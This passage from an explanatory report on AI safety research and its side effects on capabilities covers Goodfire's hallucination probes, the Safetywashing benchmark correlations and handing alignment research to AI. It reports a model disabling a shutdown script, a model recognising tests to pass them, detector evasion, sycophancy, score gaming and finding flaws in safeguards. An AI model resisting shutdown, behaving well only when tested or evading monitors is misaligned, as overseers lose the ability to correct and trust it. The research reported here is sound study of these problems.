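- 35 disappeared because corrections earlier in the answer made the model more careful later on.
- 13 disappeared because the model retracted or corrected them.
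- 42 remained.

Most of the improvement came from using the probes while the model ran. Monitoring the untrained model and inserting corrections into its text reduced hallucinations by about 31%. But the probes missed 44% of the trained model's hallucinations, and the model mishandled 42% of those they caught.

Reinforcement learning had little effect on general ability:

| Test | Subject | Original Gemma | After training |
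|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Everyday common sense | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| MMLU | School and university subjects | 69.2% | 67.2% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 72.3% | 73.0% |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 23.3% | 23.0% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 26.3% | 27.3% |

Some of these scores are far below Google's published figures for the same model, such as 84% on MATH, so only the comparison between the two columns is informative. The trained model made about as many factual claims per answer as it had before training (63.4 against 63.6), so it did not reduce its errors just by saying less. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers, Gemini chose the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time.

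One weakness of the experiment is that Gemini both supplied the labels for the probes and graded the final results, so a consistent error by Gemini would affect both. Prasad and colleagues checked many of the labels by hand to reduce this risk. They also found that repeated corrections occasionally turned an answer into poor text.

The method's low cost may matter more for the pace of AI than the reduction in hallucinations. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, while the team estimated that using Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000. Companies that train agents lack a cheap reward for tasks that can't be checked automatically, and a probe might supply one. Prasad and colleagues want to try the method on flattery and on shortening a model's code or reasoning without making it worse. But a probe can detect only what the model already represents,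 so the method helps a model use its knowledge better without adding to it. The nearly unchanged test scores are consistent with this.

### Goodfire's plan for "intentional design"

The hallucination experiment is an early example of what Goodfire calls intentional design. The company describes current training as guess-and-check. Developers train a model, test it, change something and train again, without seeing what the model learns from each example. Goodfire wants developers to be able to see what a model would learn from an example and choose which parts it learns.

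Goodfire gives the example of a text that does simple arithmetic in the style of a pirate. A model trained on many such texts gets better at arithmetic but also starts to talk like a pirate. Goodfire broke down the change that one such text would make to the model into separate concepts. Besides arithmetic and pirate speech, the text would strengthen the model's tendency to use encouraging language and phrases that begin with "So". A developer would ideally keep the arithmetic and discard the rest. Deleting the pirate part of the change doesn't work, because the model learns pirate speech another way. Goodfire says other algorithms do work, though so far mostly for relatively simple behaviours.

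Goodfire expects the same tools to produce models that learn from fewer examples and models whose training follows written principles. The first is a capability gain, which Goodfire presents as a goal. The company predicts "a dramatically better return to scale", meaning more improvement from the same computing power, and compares the change to moving from selective breeding to genetic engineering.

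Investors have taken the idea seriously. Goodfire announced the programme along with $150 million in new funding at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*. In 2026, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times that summer, while OpenAI staff were trying to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches. These sums are weak evidence of what interpretability can do now, because they reflect what buyers hope it will do.

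### The dispute over using interpretability in training

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, defends this line of research in *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals*. He argues that developers will need to train models to behave well where nobody can specify good behaviour precisely, and that some requirements are easier to state in terms of a model's internals. For example, a developer may want to know whether a model acted well only because it recognised a test. Nanda also points out that all training pushes a model towards an imperfect stand-in for what people want. He sees no reason in principle to accept stand-ins based on behaviour but forbid those based on internals.

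Critics say that Goodfire is turning a way to check models into a way to make products. They also warn that training a model against a detector may teach it to avoid detection, making the detector less informative. In response, Goodfire proposes using lightweight interpretability methods for training and reserving different, more thorough ones for testing. The company concedes that this remains hypothetical and that methods that share assumptions might fail together.

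Nanda guesses that using a model's internals purely to improve its capabilities, such as writing tidier code, would undermine later safety checks less than using them to make the model safe, because the checks are meant to detect different things. If he is right, the uses that speed up AI most directly are not the ones most likely to make interpretability unreliable as a safety test.

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, accepts the critics' warning for today's language models. In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), he offers a conditional defence of the method for AI with a more brain-like structure. People feel bad when they learn that a distant friend is suffering, so Byrnes infers that the brain's reward system can respond to a belief. The reward then changes what the person wants but doesn't directly alter the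 belief that triggered it, because the brain stores and updates beliefs and desires separately. In an AI with the same separation, a reward based on the system's beliefs would not directly train it to hide them.

Byrnes admits that this could still fail. If the AI happened to try a form of deception that the detector missed, the reward would encourage it to repeat it. He therefore claims only that the approach deserves study. His argument offers little support for Goodfire's experiments, since language models don't separate beliefs from desires in this way.

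The participants also disagreed about how soon companies would adopt such training. Nanda thought it would be a "massive pain" to add to the complicated systems that train the leading models, so companies would do it only for a large gain. One reader replied that it would take a few days' work. Nanda conceded that the simplest version, which uses a probe's output as a reward, would be easier than he had suggested. He noted that the reward models in RLHF are much like probes, since they compute a score from the last layer of a language model.

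Another critic expected Goodfire to help the leading companies train their models, because he couldn't see how else its investors would make their money back. Nanda doubted this was the plan. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Goodfire would be one of four organisations working inside OpenAI. Goodfire's part is meant for "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment", as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for the findings and will use them to improve safety, although Goodfire will also publish some of them. Mowshowitz welcomed the help but thought it looked a lot like contract work.

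The arrangement partly matches the critic's prediction. OpenAI has not said that it will use probes as rewards, and using them to monitor a training run for faults is less likely to make them unreliable. But faults can waste computing power as well as make a model unsafe, so catching them could also speed up development.

### Why DeepMind's team gave up full reverse engineering

Nanda's own team had once aimed to reverse engineer neural networks almost completely, but it had changed direction by the end of 2025. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explained that they were disappointed with the field's progress towards this goal, including their own. Most existing techniques also struggled with the behaviour that now mattered most, such as long chains of reasoning and agents acting in complicated environments.

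The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary, in the hope that each item has a single meaning. Researchers judged these networks by how accurately they could reconstruct the original activations from only a few items. The team improved that score without learning whether the improvement was useful. It expected classifiers built on the dictionary items to handle unfamiliar data better, but in practical tests they mostly did not. Sparse autoencoders were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as signs that a model represents whether it has facts about a person.

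The team now judges most of its work by proxy tasks, which are tests on today's models that stand in for larger problems on the way to safe AGI. For example, researchers might train a model to pursue a hidden goal and see whether colleagues who don't know the goal can discover it. The team tries the simplest methods first, including prompting and reading the model's written reasoning, and aims to drop an approach if it shows no promise within about two weeks. The team says it made the change because it expects more impact, not because it needs to prove its worth to Google.

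Some readers feared that this would lead the field to miss its most important discoveries, which often come from curiosity with no clear use in mind. Someone replied to one of them that the same kind of curiosity had driven much of AI's progress. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* raises a different objection, that a tool can be useful without explaining anything. It urges researchers to decide whether they want to understand the machine or improve a metric.

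Focusing interpretability research on practical tasks probably changes the kind of side effects it has on capabilities more than the amount. The induction-head study, which influenced several new architectures, came from an attempt to explain how transformers work. A team that tests its methods on finding hidden goals is less likely to make that kind of discovery. But companies can more easily adopt simple methods with measured benefits, so these methods may reach products sooner. The choice of task matters a good deal, because customers will pay for fewer hallucinations, but few will pay for a better way to find hidden goals.

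Some researchers still support the goal of fully understanding neural networks. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who had worked with Olah on InceptionV1, argued that researchers had misread the apparent tangle inside these networks. He had found that a neuron responding to both cars and cats was detecting a V shape they share. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) also reports other researchers' doubts. Potts called the argument little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

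### How much interpretability has helped safety

The best-known practical success came soon after Potts wrote that he could not point to a safety success story. When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a pattern of activations associated with recognising tests and subtracted it while the model ran, and the rate rose to about 8%.

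The result showed that the original tests had become unreliable, and Nanda and colleagues couldn't think of a method likely to have worked better. They acknowledged that the subtracted pattern might have contained something else that made the model misbehave, though they didn't think it had. The simple method also did at least as well as sparse autoencoders, which the field had worked on for years. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) used the case to argue for judging research by how well it does on practical tasks.

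It remains unclear how much safety assessments depend on such methods. Nanda described their use in Anthropic's reports on new models as experimental, and thought the company's conclusions did not rest on them. He also knew of no lie detector for AI that he would trust. An international group of more than 100 contributors set out shared research priorities after a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. The group noted that some companies use interpretability to supplement alignment tests and to monitor models in use, but found it unclear how much practical value this adds beyond simpler methods.

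Simpler methods are sometimes enough. DeepMind's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down while it was solving mathematics problems. The researchers didn't need to look inside the network, because the model's written reasoning showed confusion about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When they added an instruction that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

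Goodfire's experiments provide some of the direct comparisons needed to tell whether reading a model's internals adds anything to reading its words. Its probe found harmful training data better than a language model acting as judge and, once trained, cost a tenth as much to run. In the hallucination experiment, using probes to choose among 256 possible corrections gave a success rate almost 15 percentage points higher than using Gemma's own written judgements. Both results suggest that reading the internals can add something. They are also the most useful results for a company that wants a more reliable product.

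## Whether safety progress can be measured apart from capability progress

A company whose model makes fewer false statements can present the improvement as safety progress or as a better product. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues looked for a statistical way to tell the two apart. They compared dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks, standard tests of properties such as fairness or truthfulness, with a measure of the models' general capabilities. If a safety score rises whenever capabilities rise, a developer can improve it just by training a bigger model. The researchers call it safetywashing to present such a gain as progress on safety.

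### How the method works

Ren and colleagues collected each model's results on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled every benchmark so that the models' scores had an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of these scores that varies most from model to model. This sum, the first principal component, is the model's capabilities score.

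They then calculated the rank correlation between the capabilities score and each safety benchmark, reversing some scales so that a higher score always meant a safer model. A correlation of 100% means the two scores put the models in the same order, and −100% means the orders are reversed.

Here is an example with five invented models, two capability benchmarks and two safety benchmarks:

| Model | Mathematics | Reading | Capabilities score | Truthfulness | Jailbreaks resisted |
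|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 50% | −1.58 | 35% | 70% |
| B | 30% | 45% | −1.37 | 30% | 40% |
| C | 40% | 60% | 0.00 | 45% | 80% |
| D | 50% | 65% | 0.79 | 60% | 30% |
| E | 60% | 80% | 2.15 | 55% | 50% |

The mathematics scores have an average of 40% and a standard deviation of 14.14 points, so model E's 60% is 1.414 standard deviations above average. Its reading score is 1.633 standard deviations above average. With only two benchmarks that rise together, the analysis gives each a weight of 0.707, so E's capabilities score is 0.707 × (1.414 + 1.633) = 2.15.

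The formula for the rank correlation is:

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. On truthfulness, A and B swap places, as do D and E, so d² is 1 for four models and the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 80%. On jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, the squared differences add up to 26 and the correlation is −30%. A developer could expect a more capable model to do better on this truthfulness test without any safety work, but not on the jailbreak test.

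The capabilities score, a single number for each model, accounts for 96% of the variation in capability results among the invented models. In the real study, it accounted for 78.3% across 27 base models and 70.8% across 26 chat models.

### Which safety scores follow capability

About half of the safety benchmarks turned out to follow capability closely. These are some of the results for chat models:

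| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives good answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Gives answers that people prefer | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike when making decisions | 33.2% |
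| CrowS-Pairs | Shows little stereotyping | 28.5% |
| GCG | Resists automatically generated jailbreaks | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Does little harm in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. By this standard, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, the usual tests of alignment with human preferences, look much like ordinary capability tests. The comparison slightly exaggerates the similarity, because a score built from 12 benchmarks is less noisy than any one of them. But the result makes sense, since people prefer more capable assistants. The same overlap between preference and capability made RLHF commercially useful.

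Ren and colleagues treat any correlation below 40% as low. If safety scores were unrelated to capability, a sample of 26 models would produce a correlation above about 39% or below about -39% only one time in 20. The results for Discrim-Eval, CrowS-Pairs and GCG are therefore consistent with no relation to capability, while those for sycophancy and dangerous knowledge show that more capable models did worse.

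A small change in how researchers score a property can decide which group it falls into. Calibration means that a model is as confident as it should be, so that it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. The Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, is the sum of two parts:

Brier score = (calibration error)² + p × (1 − p)

In this simplified version, p is how often the model is right. A model that is right half the time and reports 50% confidence has no calibration error, but its Brier score is 0.25. One that is right 90% of the time and reports 90% confidence is equally well calibrated, but it scores 0.09 because it is more accurate. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while calibration error alone had a correlation of 20.1%.

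Rank correlations also ignore how much a safety score changes as capability grows. Ren and colleagues describe some benchmarks as having a high "slope", which seems to refer to the size of this change. A reader of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), an online summary of the study, pointed out that the study's methods section never mentioned the term.

### Results from newer models

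The chat models in that study are now far behind the frontier. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Benchmarks for the same safety property, such as bias or refusing harmful requests, often ranked the models differently. Scores on benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability, positively or negatively, than with scores on other tests of the same property. The findings held when the researchers separately analysed models from before and after October 2024.

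One of their examples is BBQ, a bias benchmark. In one question, the model is told that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asked who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Models' rankings on BBQ accuracy were closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than to their rankings on other bias tests. Yet BBQ is often the only bias benchmark that companies report when they release a new model.

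A benchmark's scoring method also affects the correlations. In one comparison, whether two benchmarks both used a language model as judge predicted their agreement better than whether they tested the same property. Some of the low correlations between safety and capability may therefore come from different scoring methods and provide little evidence about safety.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied how models behave as agents. They measured each model's knowledge with two question-answering tests and compared it with the model's behaviour:

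| Behaviour | Correlation with knowledge, models from 2024–25 | After adding more models |
|---|---|---|
| Completing retail tasks | 60% (20 models) | Not repeated |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios | −44% (21 models) | −16% (40 models) |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 8% (21 models) | 34% (41 models) |

Knowledge correlated clearly with task completion, but its correlation with safety was weak and depended on which models were included. Among models from the same developer, the correlations with safety were positive in some cases and negative in others, and averaged near zero. Models from different developers also differed in safety even when their knowledge was similar, which suggests that safety depends partly on developers' training choices. Wang and colleagues warn that these results do not establish causation.

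Their work also shows how easily a small sample can mislead. Across seven models, the correlation between recognising harmless behaviour and refusing harmful tasks was −64%, which suggested a trade-off. Across 18 models, the correlation was 2%. When they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 50%, positive or negative.

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) describes a test meant to separate honesty from accuracy. The test gives a model a reason to lie about a fact, then asks about the same fact neutrally and checks whether the answers agree. Across 27 models, training compute correlated at 87.3% with accuracy and −59.9% with honesty. *PropensityBench* (2025), which covers models' tendency to use dangerous capabilities, reports a correlation of only about 10% between safety and popularity with users.

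These results suggest that researchers can measure some kinds of safety separately from capability, but they don't yield a single safety score. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reuses the Safetywashing data and finds that, except for three jailbreak tests, most of the benchmarks that don't correlate with capability don't correlate with one another either. For example, a model may be hard to jailbreak and still flatter its users.

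### From correlation to cause

A correlation across models shows whether a score tends to rise with capability, but not whether a particular piece of safety research made any model more capable. Companies that spend the most on pretraining may also spend the most on safety training, which would raise both capability and safety scores without either causing the other. Base models, which have not been through post-training, provide a partial check. Among them, the correlation with capability was still 64.2% for MT-Bench and 69.7% for TruthfulQA, so safety training can't be the whole explanation.

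A strong correlation also doesn't mean that work on a property must advance capabilities. More capable models contain more knowledge about biological weapons, but researchers can try to remove it from a finished model. The attempt might make the model slightly worse at biology and would hardly make it better at anything else.

To find out what a method does, researchers have to compare a model before and after applying it. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, recommend measuring both the safety property and general capabilities. In one experiment in *The MASK Benchmark*, researchers added an instruction to the prompt of Llama-2-7B, a small model from Meta, telling it to be honest. This raised its honesty score by 12.2% without adding to its knowledge. Goodfire's experiment with probes came close to improving safety alone, since it reduced hallucinations with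 almost no change in general test scores.

But a method or idea can pass this test and still speed up AI, because before-and-after tests detect only its direct effect on a model's abilities and miss what other people do with it. RLHF initially lowered InstructGPT's scores on several public tests but made the model far more attractive to customers. Anthropic's induction-head study didn't change any company's model, so its measured effect on capabilities would have been zero, but H3's designers later drew on it.

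### Three rules for choosing projects

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, who had the idea for the Safetywashing study, wants safety researchers to prefer work that improves a safety measure without raising general capabilities. He and Mazeika apply this to truthfulness, which combines accuracy, calibration and honesty. They argue that a safety researcher does more good by working on calibration or honesty, because accuracy is already a central aim of AI research. They reject the argument that safety researchers must advance capabilities to study later problems, saying that plenty of neglected problems already exist and that other people will build the stronger models anyway.

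Hendrycks accepts that the goal is ultimately a better balance between safety and capabilities, which would permit some overlap. He doesn't trust researchers to judge that balance case by case, because the effects are uncertain, competition is strong and people easily persuade themselves that their favourite project helps. So he wants them to aim for minimal side effects on capabilities and to measure whether they succeed. *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a series of posts, makes this one of its three pillars. What counts as safety work can change under this rule. Hendrycks says that if research on resisting adversarial inputs became the best way to raise general accuracy, capabilities researchers would take it up and safety researchers should move to something else.

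Christiano replied to Hendrycks with a different rule:

value of a project = safety progress − X × acceleration of AI

Christiano thinks a project that produces ten units of safety and one of capabilities is better than one that produces one unit of safety and no capabilities, where each unit takes similar labour to discover. If one unit of capabilities causes one unit of acceleration, and it takes X units of safety to offset that acceleration, the first project is worth 10 − X and the second is worth 1. The first is therefore better whenever X is below 9. Hendrycks's rule favours the second project whatever X is.

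Christiano thinks that avoiding all overlap with capabilities research would mean giving up realistic approaches to safety, including RLHF and research on robustness, in return for small delays in AI development. He estimates that the side effects of the whole safety field do at most a tenth as much harm as the field does good, so he expects the harm to offset little of the benefit in most cases. He has more sympathy for the view that safety researchers shouldn't build bigger models just to study their problems sooner, because building them speeds up AI more and much of the safety work can wait until the models exist.

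Christiano's formula includes everything that matters, but nobody can measure X or the acceleration with any confidence, which leaves room for the convenient stories that worry Ngo. Hendrycks's rule is easier to check but counts only gains that capability tests detect. He acknowledges that a safer model is easier to sell, but considers the effect very small compared with working on capabilities directly. The history of ChatGPT makes that judgment doubtful for methods that turn a model into a successful product.

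Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, thinks dividing research into safety and capabilities is misleading. In his view, advances in alignment almost always bring AGI closer, because companies quickly use them to release products and build better tools for their own developers. An obedient model can help its user write the code for an unsafe AGI, and a truthful one can answer questions about how to build it. Critch adds that an earlier AGI is not always more dangerous, since a delay might leave an overhang of computing power. He wants researchers to work out who will receive their ideas and what those people will do with them, but admits he has no simple method for this.

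Critch bases these claims on about 15 years of following the debate rather than on measurements, and "almost always" is probably too strong for work such as removing dangerous knowledge. But his rule does cover effects that benchmarks miss. For Goodfire's probes, Hendrycks would look at the nearly unchanged test scores, while Christiano would subtract something for the customers a more reliable model attracts. Critch would ask which companies will use the probes and for what. That question became more pressing once Goodfire began working inside OpenAI.

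The choice of rule also affects what people call safety research. Ren and colleagues would reserve the term for goals that researchers can measurably separate from general capability gains. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. By that definition, RLHF work can be safety research even if it speeds up AI, though its side effects are a reason to judge it less favourably.

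### When evaluations become targets

Evaluations are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Safety researchers write them to detect problems, but once a test is public, developers can also train models to score well on it. Researchers created GPQA, for example, to provide questions hard enough for experiments on supervising AI that knows more than its supervisors. Researchers now commonly use it to measure capability, as Wang and colleagues and Goodfire did. Developers had many other tests they could train for, so GPQA alone probably made little difference to the pace of AI.

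Developers can also misuse a test to make a model look safer. BBQ includes a second set of questions, in which the text supplies the answer, for comparison with the ambiguous ones. Scores on this set have a 76.8% correlation with capability, but according to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind reported them as a measure of safety. Ren and colleagues doubt that rules about proper use can prevent this. In research on image classifiers, early measures of robustness corrected for general accuracy, but later researchers gradually stopped using them. Ren and colleagues prefer benchmarks designed to separate safety from capability, and want the correlation with capability reported for every new safety benchmark.

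Even a score that doesn't follow capability can be a poor target. R-Judge asks a model to decide whether records of an agent's actions are safe or unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. If a fraction q of the records are unsafe, a program that answers "unsafe" every time scores:

F1 = 2q / (1 + q)

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that labels every record unsafe gets an F1 score of 0.69. That beats five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested, all of which could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. A developer who trained for this score could raise it by making the model label everything unsafe.

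Tests of dangerous abilities pose a different problem, because many of these abilities are also useful. A set of tasks that shows whether an agent can break into computer systems also measures skills that a security company would pay for. If safety researchers publish the tasks along with a reliable way to score them, they save developers the work of creating their own. Researchers can limit this by publishing the results and keeping the tasks private, but this makes the results harder for others to check.

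Private tests also help when models learn to pass known ones, which is why Hobbhahn and Chan wanted to hold some deception tests in reserve. Another precaution is to pair tests where raising the score on one tends to lower the score on the other. Desai and colleagues found that models that score higher at refusing harmful requests tend to do worse on over-refusal tests, which check whether a model also refuses harmless requests. A company that publishes both scores can't make its model look better just by having it refuse more often.

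## Making AI better at alignment research

Many alignment researchers hope to hand much of their work to AI systems. In the modest version of the plan, people choose the questions and AI agents run the experiments. In the ambitious version, which researchers often call a handoff, the agents also choose the questions, and people accept some conclusions they can't fully check.

The plan aims to build a more capable AI researcher, whereas RLHF made models more useful as a by-product of making them do what people wanted. An agent that tests an alignment method has to write code, set up chips for training runs, analyse the results and predict what further training will do. It could use the same skills to test a method for making models more capable. Most of this work wouldn't qualify under Hendrycks's rule for choosing projects, which permits only minimal gains in general capabilities.

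Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny, two safety researchers, propose speeding up AI's progress in the particular skills that alignment research needs while advancing general capabilities as little as possible. They think an AI system must be broadly aligned, good at AI research and development (R&D), and good at messy conceptual questions before it can take over alignment research, and that it is safer to hand over to less capable models. They acknowledge that their approach could still speed up AI. Wei Dai has suggested something similar for strategic judgement, hoping that AI with good judgement could help people arrange a pause, though he warns that it might make matters worse.

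### How much research AI systems already do

Anthropic has tried giving a safety research project to a team of Claude agents. The project had a numerical measure of success, the share of a performance gap that the researchers managed to close:

share closed = (score reached − starting score) / (target score − starting score)

The agents closed 97% of the gap between the starting score and the target, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

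This is a remarkable result, but AI agents are particularly well suited to projects with a score, because they can try an idea, see whether the number goes up, and try another. Nobody has a comparable score for whether a model's good behaviour will survive a large increase in its abilities. Agents that can raise a safety score this quickly could probably also raise a score for accuracy or speed.

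In a second experiment, which came closer to testing judgement, Anthropic took difficult moments from real research sessions and compared Claude's choice of the next step with the human researcher's. Claude's choice matched the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Alignment and capabilities researchers both make this kind of choice every day.

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that Claude led 26% of its AI R&D in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported the same figure. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate, so the trend is probably more reliable than the exact percentage. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes fully autonomous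 recursive self-improvement as the possible end of this trend. The company says it hasn't reached that point and doesn't consider it inevitable.

### Whether the same weaknesses hold back both kinds of research

In 2026, a critic on LessWrong called it a bad bet to try to improve models' alignment research skills ahead of their other skills. Current models are bad at AI R&D and alignment research for much the same reasons. They judge evidence poorly, struggle with messy concepts and become unreliable when a task has no answer to check against. Fixing these weaknesses for the sake of alignment would probably speed up AI R&D too.

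The critic saw two ways the gains could spread. A model that learns to reason about one messy subject may get better at others. Even if it doesn't, an AI company may see that the training technique worked and apply it to other subjects. Chain-of-thought prompting, for example, might once have seemed a harmless way to get better answers to philosophical questions.

A researcher who had helped build a dataset of decision theory questions defended the idea, conceding that there were some side effects but saying that he or she thought some useful skills were fairly separate from AI R&D. Moral philosophy is the clearest case. Much of AI development consists of predicting what will happen, such as whether a change to the training will lower a model's loss. A model can become better at working out what people should value without becoming better at such predictions.

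The defender illustrated this with Ainu, a language of northern Japan with very few living speakers. Suppose one of them wants future models to debate ethics and prove theorems in Ainu. Debating ethics in Ainu overlaps heavily with debating ethics in English, which AI companies already train models to do well. The speaker could still make models much better at Ainu while hardly improving their English debating.

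Philosophy might work the same way if models already have the necessary skills but fail to use them on philosophical questions. The defender had seen hints of this in older Claude models, which sometimes recommended an action in decision theory problems on the grounds that 0 is greater than 1. The defender couldn't remember them making such mistakes in other subjects. A few examples might be enough to teach a model to use its ordinary arithmetic on these problems.

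The Ainu example shows that two skills can overlap without improving together, but it is a favourable case because vocabulary and grammar are easy to separate from reasoning. Careful thinking about confusing questions may be harder to confine to one subject. Another participant doubted that it would matter much if this skill spread to other subjects, because AI progress depends largely on narrow engineering skills, such as running ever larger post-training systems. They thought a model that reasoned as well as a human philosopher would be unlikely to invent the next attention mechanism. The critic was less sure, since someone still has to think of new architectures, or ways for models to keep learning after training, and that requires creativity and reasoning about problems with no known answer.

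### Which kinds of training have carried over

Some past improvements did generalise widely. Pretraining makes models better at almost everything, though it takes enormous amounts of varied text. Teaching models to follow instructions also generalises well. InstructGPT could follow some instructions about code and some in languages other than English, although its fine-tuning data contained few examples of either. Step-by-step reasoning helped with many kinds of task. The critic also pointed out that training on logic problems had improved models' results on unrelated mathematics tests.

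Training a model on a single subject seems to improve its other abilities less. The defender had often suggested philosophy datasets to capabilities researchers, who tended to reply that the material was too different from the tasks models are used for to help much. The researchers had found that, at smaller scales, training on one type of task usually doesn't generalise far. This evidence is second-hand, but the researchers would have good reason to want the data if they expected it to improve their models in general.

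Safetywashing reports a strong correlation across existing models between recognising moral considerations and general capability. This fits the critic's view that models will gain many of the skills needed for alignment research without special effort. But comparing existing models can't show whether teaching a model moral philosophy would make it better at anything else.

The defender also argued that philosophy is a poor subject for making models creative. When a computer can check the answers, developers can have a model attempt a problem a huge number of times and reward the one attempt that succeeds in an unexpected way. Without a reliable check, they can't find that attempt. Suppose one answer in a million is brilliant, and a grader recognises it but also wrongly approves 1% of the others. The grader will approve about 10,000 bad answers along with the good one, and training on them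 will teach the model little except how to get the grader's approval. A company that wanted its models to be more inventive AI researchers would do better to train them on mathematics and programming.

By this argument, philosophical datasets look fairly safe, but better graders look riskier. A method that reliably identified good philosophical answers might also help companies train agents for other work that computers can't check. The improvements that spread furthest changed how a model approached tasks in general, while those that didn't spread mostly gave it practice in one subject. On that evidence, recording philosophers' discussions for training data, as the defender suggested, carries much less risk than inventing a new way to train on questions without a known answer.

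The defender mostly agreed that developing new general techniques wasn't the best use of safety researchers' time, but mainly because somebody else would develop them anyway.

### Whether outsiders' work would be redundant

AI companies already spend huge sums on making models better at coding, mathematics and AI R&D. A small group of safety researchers working on the same skills would add little, and so would do little harm or good. The defender therefore thought that missing the chance to do more useful work was a stronger reason to avoid such projects than the risk of advancing capabilities. Researchers who try not to waste their time will choose skills that companies neglect, and will therefore avoid many of the projects that would speed up AI most directly.

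Christiano's model of side effects gives a rough estimate of the harm done when a safety researcher works on a general skill. Suppose 10,000 people are already improving that skill, and the researcher joins them for a month and is as productive as the rest. Progress then comes one ten-thousandth of a month sooner, or about four minutes. If 600 people work on AI safety, together they lose about 43 hours, or 6% of the month that the researcher gave up. If lost time does ten times as much harm as the loss of safety research alone, as Christiano guessed, the figure is 60%. That is still less than the loss of the researcher's month, but it is not negligible. The figure falls to about 18% if, as Christiano also estimated, adding 10% more people speeds up progress by only 3%.

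The calculation assumes that the newcomer is an average contributor. *Your speculations about capabilities are not automatically safe* (Cameron D., 2026) questions this assumption in a related case, where safety researchers discuss AI capabilities in public. These researchers often reason that specialists at AI companies have thought about the subject longer and more deeply, so nothing they write will be new to those specialists. Cameron D. used to accept this but now thinks it is wrong, partly because some questions have so many parts and connections to other fields that there are always more lines of thought to pursue. In economics, for instance, two psychologists developed prospect theory, which transformed the study of how people make decisions under risk.

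Cameron D. doesn't know what, if anything, safety researchers should do about this. The objection applies more to new ideas than to routine work such as writing test questions, because one good idea can be worth more than many months of average work.

The critic noticed a tension in the case for selective acceleration. Its supporters tend to say that conceptual reasoning will be easy to improve because companies neglect it, but when somebody raises side effects, they reply that companies have already found all the easy improvements. These claims are hard to reconcile if conceptual reasoning overlaps with general capabilities. The defender again answered with the example of the Ainu speaker, who can make rapid progress on a neglected skill while adding almost nothing to the well-funded skills it draws on.

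Safety researchers can't assume that a skill would have been developed anyway if companies aren't working on it. The defender was most worried about abilities that would help an AI seize power but have little commercial value, such as finding flaws in the safeguards that restrict a possibly misaligned model. Safety researchers who trained a model to find these flaws, perhaps in order to fix them, could have a large effect because nobody else was trying.

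### Whether skill or trust limits the handover

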